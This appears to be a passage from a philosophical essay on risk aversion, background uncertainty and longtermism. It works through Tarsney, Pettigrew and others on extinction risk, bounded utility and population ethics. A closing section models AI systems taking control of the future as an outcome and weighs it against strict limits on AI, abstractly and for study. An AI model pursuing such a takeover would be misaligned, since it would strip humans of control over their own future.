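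Many marginal choices do not add up to a decisive one merely because their combined effect is large. If a million donors each give up 100 lives to reduce extinction risk by 10<sup>−9</sup>, together they give up 100 million lives to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. The ratio of lives given up to the reduction in the probability of extinction is 10<sup>11</sup> for each donor and for the group. It rises only if later donations reduce the risk by less than earlier ones.

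### What a million dollars could buy

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines a philanthropic organization that can spend $1 million on public health or on reducing existential risk. Spending it on vitamin A supplements, at about $3,000 per life, would save around 333 people. He supposes, as a deliberately cautious estimate, that spending it on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

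He first asks which option is better on average. The benefit of preventing extinction lasts only until a later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe or the rise of a new civilization that would have replaced ours anyway. If humanity settles space, reducing the risk is better when such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years, but if humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years. Both figures rest on cautious assumptions.

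When he allows for uncertainty about these assumptions, reducing the risk is at least 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> times better on average. But nearly all of this advantage comes from a scenario to which he gives a probability of at least 10<sup>−12</sup>, in which humanity settles space, rarely suffers such events and captures most of the energy of its stars. If only this scenario produced a future larger than the spread, the relevant p would be 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>, and dominance would require a spread of about 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> LE. So a huge expected advantage doesn't show that the donor must choose the long shot.

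The published version, Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), also cites more optimistic estimates of the reduction in risk. The results below apply the rule of thumb to each estimate and assume that survival leads to a future larger than the spread.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk per $1 million | Spread needed (LE) |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's cautious figure | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
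| Biosecurity, lowest estimate of the danger | 6.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Biosecurity, highest estimate of the danger | 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| $100 billion reduces risk by one percentage point | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

All four estimates, even the most optimistic, require a spread larger than Tarsney's minimum of 10<sup>9</sup> LE, but uncertainty about Earth's past could still be enough for each of them. If saving a person adds 30 good years, the most demanding estimate requires someone to be unsure of the average value of a past vertebrate's life by the equivalent of a little over four hours of good human life.

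Tarsney concludes that our background uncertainty is probably great enough that even people who are wary of tiny probabilities must prioritize existential risk when doing so is better on average. But he calls this conclusion "not particularly robust" and says other reasonable estimates might reverse it. He regards choices like the organization's as borderline.

### If survival could be terrible

Tarsney's comparison of a sure benefit with a long shot has no outcome worse than zero. But a surviving humanity might create a future full of misery, and the size of such a future matters even in a marginal choice.

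Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a probability m of a future as bad as the best future is good, and otherwise gets the best future. Reducing extinction risk by p then adds a probability pm of the terrible future. If the terrible future's disvalue is far larger than the spread of the background value, background value alone is extremely unlikely to bring the total anywhere near that low. Reducing the risk therefore makes some extremely bad totals more likely, so it cannot dominate leaving the risk unchanged.

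With a Laplace background, reducing the risk can dominate only if a/b is less than ln((1 − m)/m), even when it requires no sacrifice. The spread must be at least 63 percent of the value of the best future if m is 10 percent, and still about 10 percent of that value if m is one in a million. With a Cauchy background, small chances of misery are much less of an obstacle, but if the spread is 10<sup>11</sup> LE and the best future is worth 10<sup>52</sup> LE, m must be below about 1 in 10<sup>42</sup>. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that survival would not turn out badly.

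A person who refuses for this reason need not have an unusual attitude to risk. If m is 10 percent, reducing the risk raises the chance of a splendid future by nine times as much as it raises the chance of a terrible one. She can refuse if she thinks avoiding the terrible future is more than nine times as important as achieving the splendid one.

Causes that humanity shares with distant civilizations matter less in a marginal choice, because the remaining independent uncertainty only has to exceed s/p. But because of these shared causes, someone who expects the universe to be bad overall may doubt that reducing extinction risk is better even on average.

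A donor can avoid the problem of terrible futures by funding work that makes them less likely without changing the chance of survival. Such work shifts probability from terrible futures to good ones, so she gives up only a modest good, and the s/IQR rule applies again.

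## Which value counts as background

Someone who gives equal weight to value everywhere counts all of it as background. Others can agree with her about every probability and still be right to treat humanity's future as an enormous stake, because they care about less of the universe or add up its value differently.

### Caring about part of the universe

Tarsney calls people *parochial* if they care only about a limited circle, such as their family, their country, the human species or life that originates on Earth. He argues that background uncertainty still constrains them in most ordinary choices. Even someone who cares only about herself is quite unsure how good her life will be overall, and that uncertainty is larger than the difference most of her decisions could make.

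A decision to risk her life, by contrast, puts all her remaining years at stake. The only background left is how good her life has been so far, which she largely knows. A choice about extinction is like this for anyone who cares only about humanity.

Suppose such a person's uncertainty about the average value of past human lives is a full LE. About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have lived, so the spread in her estimate of their total value is 10<sup>11</sup> LE. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) calculate in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if 10 billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. Even this modest future is a million times the spread, so she may refuse almost any gamble with it.

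Someone who cares about all life from Earth can also count the more than 10<sup>21</sup> vertebrates that have probably lived. If she is unsure of the average value of their lives by a thousandth of an LE (about 11 days of good human life, if an LE is 30 good years), her spread for their total value is 10<sup>18</sup> LE. That is ten times the value of the future confined to Earth, so that future is a fairly small stake by comparison.

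Settling space reverses this. For Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives to be an equally small stake, someone who cares only about life from Earth would have to be unsure of the average past animal's value by 10<sup>32</sup> LE, which is absurd. A higher estimate of humanity's potential usually makes the background value more uncertain too for an impartial person, but it does not make the past of life on Earth any more uncertain.

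The answer also depends on how much small animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, however, they are equivalent to only about 10<sup>13</sup> humans. That is too few to make even a future confined to Earth a small stake by comparison.

Tarsney's case for heavy tails is weaker here too, because the size of the universe no longer matters. His other arguments assume that the total has no fixed limits, but Earth's past contains a finite number of animals with finite brains. He is inclined to say that people should assign zero probability only to what is impossible a priori or directly contradicted by observation, but he acknowledges that this is controversial and does not defend it.

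Many people are partly parochial and partly impartial. Tarsney describes someone who cares about the total value of the universe but also about keeping her promises, being a good friend and pursuing her own projects. These concerns barely affect his result in everyday choices, because only the most extreme moral views give them a weight close to a billion LE.

Partiality toward humanity has a larger effect, because its weight grows with the size of the future. Suppose an impartial person has a Laplace background whose spread is ten times the stake. She must prefer a gamble on the best future to a guaranteed future half as good once the chance of success reaches 51.7 percent. If she counts each human descendant as much as ten beings elsewhere, the stake is ten times larger and the threshold rises to 66.7 percent. If she counts each as much as a hundred, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

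### A ceiling on the value of the universe

A person can also be impartial but think that additional good matters less and less, so that the value of a universe approaches a ceiling however many happy lives it contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine such *bounded* views in *No Easy Eutopia*. They measure value by choices between gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is exactly as good as the second for certain. Value in this sense is what decision theorists call utility.

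One reason to put a ceiling on utility is that it seems to let a person refuse extreme gambles with humanity's future. In one such gamble, humanity can either have a "common-sense utopia" for certain, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives within the solar system, or take a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly ideal future on a cosmic scale, with extinction otherwise. Anyone whose utility rises in proportion to the resources put to good use has to take the gamble, because by one estimate humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

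Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes almost no difference in practice. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value by only a tiny proportion, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

Whether this is right depends on how utility approaches the ceiling. Let T be the total value of the universe and V the value of humanity's best future. Suppose one person's utility is T/(T + k) and another's is 1 − e<sup>−T/k</sup>, where the constant k sets how quickly utility nears the ceiling. Each person's k is set so that half of V, in an otherwise empty universe, would bring their utility to 90 percent of the ceiling. The table shows how likely the best future must be for each person to prefer a gamble on it to a guaranteed half of V, assuming both know exactly how much value the rest of the universe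 contains.

| Value of the rest of the universe | Utility T/(T + k) | Utility 1 − e<sup>−T/k</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 91% |
| V | 66% | 91% |
| 10V | 52.4% | 91% |
| 100V | 50.2% | 91% |

As Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, the first person is almost risk-neutral about humanity's future in a large universe. The second person is equally cautious in any universe, because her utility is exponential and a known background only rescales it.

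Uncertainty about the background can require the second person to accept the gamble too, even though the background's size alone cannot. If the background has a Laplace distribution with a spread of 10V, the gamble dominates once its chance of success reaches 51.7 percent, so she must accept it, provided that, as before, her utility stops falling at some extremely bad total. A large universe is enough to make some bounded utility functions approximately linear, but others also require a wide spread with heavy tails.

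### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Someone could instead apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. Her utility then depends only on how much value humanity adds, so the size of the rest of the universe and her uncertainty about it don't affect her choices. She can remain very risk-averse about humanity's future even if that future is a negligible part of the universe's total value.

This requires the ceiling to be low enough for humanity to get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling that matched ordinary moral intuitions would be low, and they consider one at most twice the value of common-sense utopia. That is extremely low on a cosmic scale, because it makes the good use of one solar system worth at least half as much as the good use of billions of galaxies. With such a ceiling, a person would never give up common-sense utopia for less than an even chance of something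 better, however good.

Someone who is risk-averse about the value humanity is responsible for, rather than about the universe's total value, sometimes has to choose a stochastically dominated option. If the spread of background value is 10V and she chooses a guaranteed half of the best future's value over a 60 percent chance of all of it, she lowers the chance that the universe reaches any given total value. She can reply that she never cared about that total. But this is a substantial concession for anyone who began by caring about how much good there is, because it makes a life matter more or less depending on whether humanity is responsible for it.

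She also has to decide how to combine good and bad things. She could apply separate limits to the total good and the total bad, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that this would make her extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. If a common-sense utopia reaches half the limit for good things, a solar system of equally intense misery reaches half the limit for bad things. A civilization that fills every reachable galaxy with flourishing, but devotes one star system's resources to misery, would then achieve less than half the possible value.

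The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things then cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia gives that future most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange too.

Extinction can also be attractive if value has a low upper limit but no matching lower limit. In one illustration, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If survival leads to one or the other, extinction is better when the chance of the worst future is above about 1 in 10,000.

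Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling needs a way to compare the stakes on each view. Moorhouse and MacAskill use two options to show how much the choice of method matters. The cautious option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

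The cautious option is much better if a decision-maker assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. That changes if she instead compares the views by matching them where they seem to agree, such as on how bad suffering is, which makes the ambitious option much better.

They reject the first method because it makes the weight given to each view depend on how much of the universe humanity can affect. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that humanity could affect over a billion times more than previously thought, anyone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was. Under the methods they find most plausible, more is at stake in humanity's best future if value has no ceiling, so the unbounded view has more influence over choices between good futures.

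### Average welfare in a large universe

In population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, a large background has a similar effect. *Average utilitarians* judge a world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so they seem to have little reason to care how many people the future contains.

Suppose that 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1, are the only people who will ever exist unless someone creates more. Doubling their welfare raises the average to 2. Creating new people with a welfare of 1.5 cannot raise the average above 1.5, so an average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people, however many new ones she could create. But if 10 trillion beings with an average welfare of zero also exist elsewhere, she prefers to create the new people once she can create more than about 6.7 billion of them.

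The reason is simple arithmetic. If N beings in the background have an average welfare of c, then adding n people with an average welfare of w raises the overall average by

n(w − c) / (n + N)

When N is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, and the benefit is nearly proportional to n(w − c). This is the formula for *critical-level utilitarianism*, which adds up how much each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, here c.

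Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism in this way as the background population grows. They prove the same for variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows, but can't give a general figure for how large the background must be. Several egalitarian views converge with *prioritarianism*, which adds up benefits but gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. But one egalitarian view, which discounts each person's welfare geometrically according to how many others are worse off, converges with a view that gives the worst off absolute priority.

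The formula also shows that an average utilitarian who maximizes expected average welfare is nearly risk-neutral about population size only if the background population, N, is many times larger than n, the population of humanity's largest possible future. If N is a hundredth of n, she prefers a guaranteed future with half as many people unless the chance of the largest future is above 99 percent. The threshold is 67 percent if N equals n, 52.4 percent if N is ten times n and 50.2 percent if N is a hundred times n.

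Tarsney and Thomas ask how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. In their example, 10<sup>10</sup> people are alive now, and if humanity survives, 10<sup>17</sup> people will live in the future and be twice as well off as people now. The background has an average welfare of zero, and the risk of extinction is 50 percent. Their results imply the following sacrifices for reducing that risk by one in 100 million.

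| Moral view | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 0.000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10<sup>20</sup> | 20% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any | 20% |

The background of 10<sup>13</sup> is the paper's most cautious estimate of Earth's past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neurons. It is much smaller than the possible future population, but it still makes extinction about 2,000 times as important to an average utilitarian as it would be with no background. A background of 10<sup>20</sup> could consist of past vertebrates or of a thousand civilizations like ours, and it makes the two views almost indistinguishable.

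They conclude that if the background is larger than the present population but smaller than the potential future one, the importance of extinction grows with the size of the background and hardly depends on how many people the future could contain. If the background is much larger than the potential future population, the importance of extinction grows with the size of that population instead.

If the future contains Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives and the background population is 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates, an average utilitarian would still give up a fifth of present welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. A critical-level utilitarian would make the same sacrifice for a reduction of 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>. So an average utilitarian can care a great deal about extinction while being far from risk-neutral about the size of the future.

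Only other civilizations could provide a background larger than the future Bostrom describes. If civilizations are spread evenly through the universe, nearly all of them are beyond our reach. But Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident that other civilizations exist than they are in their estimates for Earth's past.

This uncertainty is a problem because their result about gambles requires certainty that the background is large enough. Suppose an average utilitarian can have half of the largest possible future for certain or a 60 percent chance of all of it. If humanity is alone, the background is only Earth's past, and even half of the largest future would largely determine the average, so she loses a great deal by gambling. If the background is 100 times as large as the largest future, she gains only slightly by gambling, because humanity hardly affects the average. She should therefore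 refuse the gamble if the chance that humanity is alone is more than about 0.24 percent.

Another rule that Tarsney and Thomas mention avoids this problem. It divides the *expected* total welfare by the *expected* population. The possibility of a very large background then makes the expected population large under both options, so an average utilitarian accepts the gamble even if she is quite likely to be alone. Her attitude to existential gambles can therefore depend on how she extends her view to cases of uncertainty, and there is no consensus on how to do that.

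The background also affects whether extinction is bad. If it consists mostly of small wild animals, its average welfare is probably near zero and perhaps slightly negative. Humanity's survival then improves the average as long as future people have good lives. If it consists mostly of advanced civilizations, its average could be very high or very low. If it exceeds the average in humanity's future, survival makes the world worse for an average utilitarian, even if every future person is happy. On Tarsney's account, only uncertainty about distant welfare matters, but an average utilitarian also needs to know how high that welfare is.

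She could avoid this by counting only beings in the part of space and time that her choice could affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that she would no longer be trying to make the world better, only her part of it. Two people who follow this rule can also defeat each other's aims.

In one example, the first person creates either someone with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second person chooses, or someone with a welfare of −1, who will live afterward. The second person then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If the first person creates the life at 0, the second ignores it and creates the one person at 6, so the average is 3 from the first person's point of view. If the first person creates the unhappy person, the second does better by creating the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. The first person therefore creates the unhappy person,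 although both would prefer the life at 0 followed by three lives at 5.

### When distant agents choose alike

Background value has to be independent of the choice, but decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence matters. Suppose someone in a distant galaxy is very similar to you and faces the same decision. You can't affect what she does, but your choosing the gamble is evidence that she will choose it too. Under *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your choice causes, while under *evidential decision theory*, you should also consider what it is evidence for.

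Tarsney stays neutral between causal and evidential decision theory and requires only that the background be independent according to whichever probabilities are relevant to decisions. A causal decision theorist counts the result of the distant person's gamble as background, while an evidential decision theorist counts it as part of the stake, which could therefore be vast.

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality, which means ranking options by expected value, at least for moral decisions and given plausible empirical assumptions. He argues that this holds even when evidential decision theory is combined with a theory that otherwise allows risk aversion.

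A simple model shows how correlated choices could have this effect. Suppose each civilization can have half of its best future for certain or a 60 percent chance of all of it. All civilizations make the same choice, but their gambles succeed or fail independently. With one civilization, there is a 40 percent chance that gambling produces less total value than playing safe. With ten, the chance is 17 percent, with a hundred it is 1.7 percent, and with a thousand it is about 7 in 100 billion.

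This resembles the traditional argument that maximizing expected value does best over a long series of gambles, except that these gambles are spread across space instead of time. One objection to the traditional argument is that a civilization that dies out has no later gambles in which to recover. That objection does not apply here, because other civilizations still take their gambles.

With a finite number of civilizations, some people would still refuse the gambles, since all of them could fail. Someone with exponential utility who refuses one of these gambles also refuses any number of independent copies, because the copies together have the same riskiness as one. A gamble's riskiness R solves E[e<sup>−X/R</sup>] = 1, and for independent copies this average is a product of factors that each equal 1. Some ordinary background uncertainty is enough to remove this exception.

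In this case R is about 1.23V. With a Laplace background, gambling therefore dominates once the spread reaches about 1.7V, whether one civilization makes the choice or a billion do. Counting the other civilizations makes the stake much larger but doesn't increase the spread needed for dominance.

The model assumes that the other civilizations choose alike, that their results are independent and that some uncertain value doesn't depend on any of their choices. Independence is the most fragile assumption. If a shared cause makes all the gambles succeed or fail together, a thousand civilizations in effect face a single gamble a thousand times as large, and the spread must then be about 1,700V. The model also doesn't apply to a parochial person, who has no reason to count what happens to other civilizations.

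Correlated choices can have an even larger effect on long shots. The donor who gives up 100 lives to reduce extinction risk by 10<sup>−9</sup> will almost certainly achieve nothing. But suppose her choice is strong evidence that 10 billion similar donors, each in a different civilization, will do the same. Together they give up 10<sup>12</sup> lives and save about ten civilizations on average, with about a 0.005 percent chance of saving none.

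An evidential decision theorist no longer faces the tiny probability that made the choice seem objectionable, but only if there are a great many donors. The smallest closed universe that fits the cautious bound has only about 7,500 reachable regions, so either each region would have to contain more than a million donor civilizations or the universe would have to be far larger.

This may matter even to someone who is not convinced of evidential decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should hedge by giving extra weight to the theory on which more is at stake. If her choice is evidence about what many distant agents do, far more is at stake on the evidential theory. In their view, she should then follow it when the two conflict, even if she finds the causal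 theory significantly more plausible. A risk-averse person might resist this hedging, because weighting stakes by their probability of being real is very close to maximizing expected value.

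## Extinction and AI takeover worked through

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that caution may give an altruist reason not to protect humanity from extinction. Preventing extinction makes a long happy future more likely, but it also makes a long miserable one more likely. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may care more about the added risk of misery. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude and doesn't recommend acting on the argument. He expects many readers to reject one of its moral premises instead.

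### Pettigrew's argument

He relies on Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. We can calculate an ordinary expected value by starting with the worst outcome and adding each improvement on it, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. In Buchak's theory, a person first adjusts those chances with a risk function R, which rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If the outcomes from worst to best are u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, …, u<sub>n</sub>, and P<sub>i</sub> is the chance of getting at least u<sub>i</sub>, an option is worth

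u<sub>1</sub> + R(P<sub>2</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + … + R(P<sub>n</sub>)(u<sub>n</sub> − u<sub>n−1</sub>)

If R(x) = x, this is the expected value. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x<sup>k</sup> with k above 1, which shrinks every chance short of certainty, and smaller chances by a larger proportion. With k = 1.5, a 50 percent chance of 100 happy lives is worth about as much as 35 for certain, and a 10 percent chance is worth about 3. Pettigrew considers this mild risk aversion.

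His model has four possible futures, two of which last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

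A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that lowers the chance of extinction, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works toward a painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other three futures change in proportion. Pettigrew writes 1 in 10,000 in his text but uses the smaller figure in his formulas. On average, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years and the Quiet End Foundation removes as many.

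With k = 1.5, the ranking reverses. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its chance of 1 in 100,000 now counts for only about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future counts for about 15 in 100 million, because R lowers the chance of avoiding it. The donor gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last. In this model, the ranking reverses when k exceeds about 1.41. At that value, a 50 percent chance of 100 lives is still worth about 38 lives for certain.

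The theory alone does not favor extinction. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022), which gives an earlier version of the argument, reports that Buchak has used the theory to argue that averting extinction should come before improving people's health today. But she puts improving health today before making a wonderful long-term future more likely.

Pettigrew also argues that even donors who aren't risk-averse should act as if they were, because their choice affects other people, most of whom are risk-averse. He imagines the leader of eight roped hikers at a dangerous point in a climb. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back. More generally, he suggests averaging the risk functions of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious.

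### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely. This holds for every attitude to risk and doesn't require background uncertainty, because the first change dominates the second.

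A defender of Pettigrew could say that threats of misery are too hard to remove, since they may return at any time in a billion years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that trying to hasten extinction would probably make these threats worse. Humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, and violent causes such as war could instead leave survivors in a poorer and less cooperative world. This is a strong reply to the claim that anyone should hasten extinction, but it does not show that a risk-averse altruist should work to *prevent* extinction. That part of Pettigrew's argument matters more for most donors.

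Pettigrew considers another possible reply, that art, science and other achievements give the happy future value beyond happiness without making the miserable one any worse. In his model, they would have to make the happy future nearly three times as valuable to restore the usual ranking if k = 1.5, and about nine times as valuable if k = 1.6.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that altruists should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They explain the hiking case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. The same duty explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even if nobody knows how cautious the patient is in general.

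They give an example in which deferring to people's attitudes makes no difference to the overall pattern of benefits. Buchak's theory allows Ann and Bob each to prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble that usually gives the same benefit but has a 1 percent chance of a large benefit and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They may also both prefer a 1 percent chance of the large benefit to a 2 percent chance of the small one. One policy gives the certain benefit to one of them and the 1 percent chance of the large benefit to the other. A second policy gives each person the less preferred alternative. The two policies can be arranged to produce the same benefits in every case and differ only in who gets them. An impartial policymaker therefore has no obvious reason to give anything up for the first policy, although both people prefer it.

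Future people raise a further problem, because a choice can determine who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. In one case, a woman can have a child now, who will grow up cautious and may be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and will be moderately happy. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues more generally that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

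This dispute about whose attitude should count matters only if different attitudes favor different options. With enough background uncertainty, they would all favor the same option.

### Survival with the rest of the universe included

Pettigrew's donor considers only what happens to humanity. If she cares about the total value of the universe, she should apply her risk function, R, to the chances of reaching each level of that total. Buchak's theory never recommends a dominated option, because an option with a better chance of reaching every level of value also has a higher R at every level. A weighted average of risk functions is also a risk function, so a group's combined attitude obeys the same rule. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore holds only if preventing extinction does not dominate, so the stake must not be small compared with the spread.

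A simple version shows how large a spread is enough. This calculation is not Pettigrew's, but it follows from the exact condition that Mu and colleagues proved. Suppose survival is worth G with probability p and −G otherwise, and extinction is worth zero, so the stake is 2G. With a Laplace background of scale b, survival dominates extinction when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + e<sup>−G/b</sup>)

or equivalently when the odds of a good future against a bad one are at least e<sup>G/b</sup>.

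| G/b | Spread | Extinction dominates up to p of about | Survival dominates from p of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9G | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1.39G | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.139G | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Extinction lies exactly halfway between the best and worst outcomes here, so the thresholds are the same as for choosing between half a future for certain and a gamble on all of it. Someone who gives survival a 60 percent chance of turning out well must favor survival if her spread is 13.9G, but may favor either survival or extinction if it is 1.39G.

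Greater confidence can make up for a narrower spread, but she has to square the odds to halve the spread she needs. Even at odds of a million to one, she needs a spread of a tenth of G.

Pettigrew's model also includes a middling future and extinction, but these differ so little in value compared with 10<sup>19</sup> that only the odds between the two long futures matter much. A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds 100 times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, so it dominates doing nothing once the spread of the background value is about 30 percent of the happy future's value. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the gift, and with a Cauchy background it is about 9 percent.

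At those spreads, every donor favors the fund, whatever her attitude to risk. The donor with k = 1.5 switches to it at a much smaller Laplace spread, about half a percent of the happy future's value. She discounted the happy future heavily because she had almost no other chance of reaching such high totals. Even modest background uncertainty gives her a fair chance of reaching the lower part of that range anyway, so she discounts improvements there much less.

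The result is more sensitive to how the gift changes the odds. In Pettigrew's earlier version, the Happy Future Fund adds only three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. It then dominates doing nothing only if the spread is at least about 1.26 times the happy future's value.

Whether a donor's spread is wide enough depends on whose welfare she counts. With Pettigrew's main numbers, she needs a spread of about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> happy years, or 10<sup>17</sup> LE if one LE is 30 such years. His model counts only human pleasure and pain. Even if she is very uncertain about past human lives, her spread is only about 10<sup>11</sup> LE, a million times too small, so she may still refuse to fund work to prevent extinction.

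Pettigrew thinks counting animals and artificial minds is unlikely to change the problem much, because it adds to both the happiness of the good future and the misery of the bad one. But counting them also adds background value. If the donor is unsure of the average value of past vertebrates' lives by one ten-thousandth of an LE, or about a day of good human life, her uncertainty about background value has the necessary spread. If it also has heavy enough tails, she must prefer the Happy Future Fund to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Quiet End Foundation.

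This works because Pettigrew's long futures take place on Earth. If the happy and miserable futures each contained Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the donor would need a spread of about 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> LE, which could only come from distant civilizations. Her choice would then depend on how common she thinks those civilizations are and on whether their fates are independent of ours.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which a choice about human extinction is not a small gamble beside the value of the rest of the universe. There is a 30 percent chance that all civilizations become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that they all become utopias. A planetary utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet zero. On Buchak's theory, someone with the risk function R(x) = x<sup>2</sup> values the survival of one planet at −2, so she prefers its extinction. Humanity can die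 out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilization on a second planet as well as its own. Dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting might let humanity prevent the same unacceptable gamble elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling but leave open whether it is a good reason to reject the theory.

The second planet doesn't count as background value for a choice about the first, because its fate isn't independent of ours. Suppose the universe also contains other, independent value that follows a Laplace distribution. If the two planets' fates were independent, our survival would dominate extinction once the spread of this other value reached 1.6 times the value of a utopia. Because the planets share a fate, the spread has to reach 4.9 times the value of a utopia. The second planet therefore makes dominance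 harder to achieve, even though it makes the total more uncertain.

### What a takeover would be worth

If AI systems took control of the future from humans, they might fill the reachable region with minds of their own. That future could be almost as good as one under human control, empty of value, or terrible. Let G now be the value of the best human-controlled future, and let a takeover future be worth *a*G. If those are the best and worst possible outcomes, the stake is (1 − *a*)G. At *a* = 0, a takeover is no better than extinction and the stake is G. At *a* = 0.9 the stake is a tenth of G, and at *a* = −1 it is 2G.

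Suppose strict limits on AI guarantee a human-controlled future worth 95 percent of the best one, while looser limits lead to either the best future or a takeover. The last three columns show the highest chance of takeover at which the looser limits dominate, assuming a Laplace background. Above that chance, a risk-averse person may choose the strict limits.

| Value of a takeover future | Stake | Looser limits better on average up to | Spread 10G | Spread G | Spread 0.1G |
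|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9G | 0.1G | 50% | 49.8% | 48% | 33% |
| 0 | G | 5% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1 in a million |
| −G | 2G | 2.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.9G or −0.9G, equally likely | 1.9G | 5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7 in a trillion |

If a takeover future is worth 0.9G, the background spread hardly matters, because a risk-averse person must accept a 33 percent chance of takeover even when the spread is only 0.1G. If a takeover future is worth nothing, she may refuse almost any chance of takeover when the spread is 0.1G and a 4 percent chance when it is G, but she must accept a 4 percent chance when it is 10G.

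The last row shows why an average estimate of *a* isn't enough. A takeover future that is equally likely to be worth 0.9G or −0.9G is worth nothing on average, yet with a spread of G it halves the risk she has to accept. If her uncertainty comes from not knowing whether AI systems have good lives, or any experiences at all, the answer may affect the background too. Only the background uncertainty that would remain if she knew the answer helps to make the looser limits dominant.

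The small stake at *a* = 0.9 also depends on a takeover being the worst possible outcome. If looser limits could also lead to extinction, the stake is G again. With a spread of 0.1G, an extinction risk of just over 1 in a million is enough to let her refuse, however good a takeover would be.

People who disagree about *a* may also disagree about the background value. Someone who cares only about humans will value a takeover future at zero or below and has little background value to be unsure about. Someone who gives AI systems' welfare equal weight may think a takeover future could be quite good, and also counts distant minds in the background. The first person has more at stake in a takeover and a smaller spread in background value, so the dominance argument may apply to the second person but hardly at all to the first.

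### Surviving and flourishing

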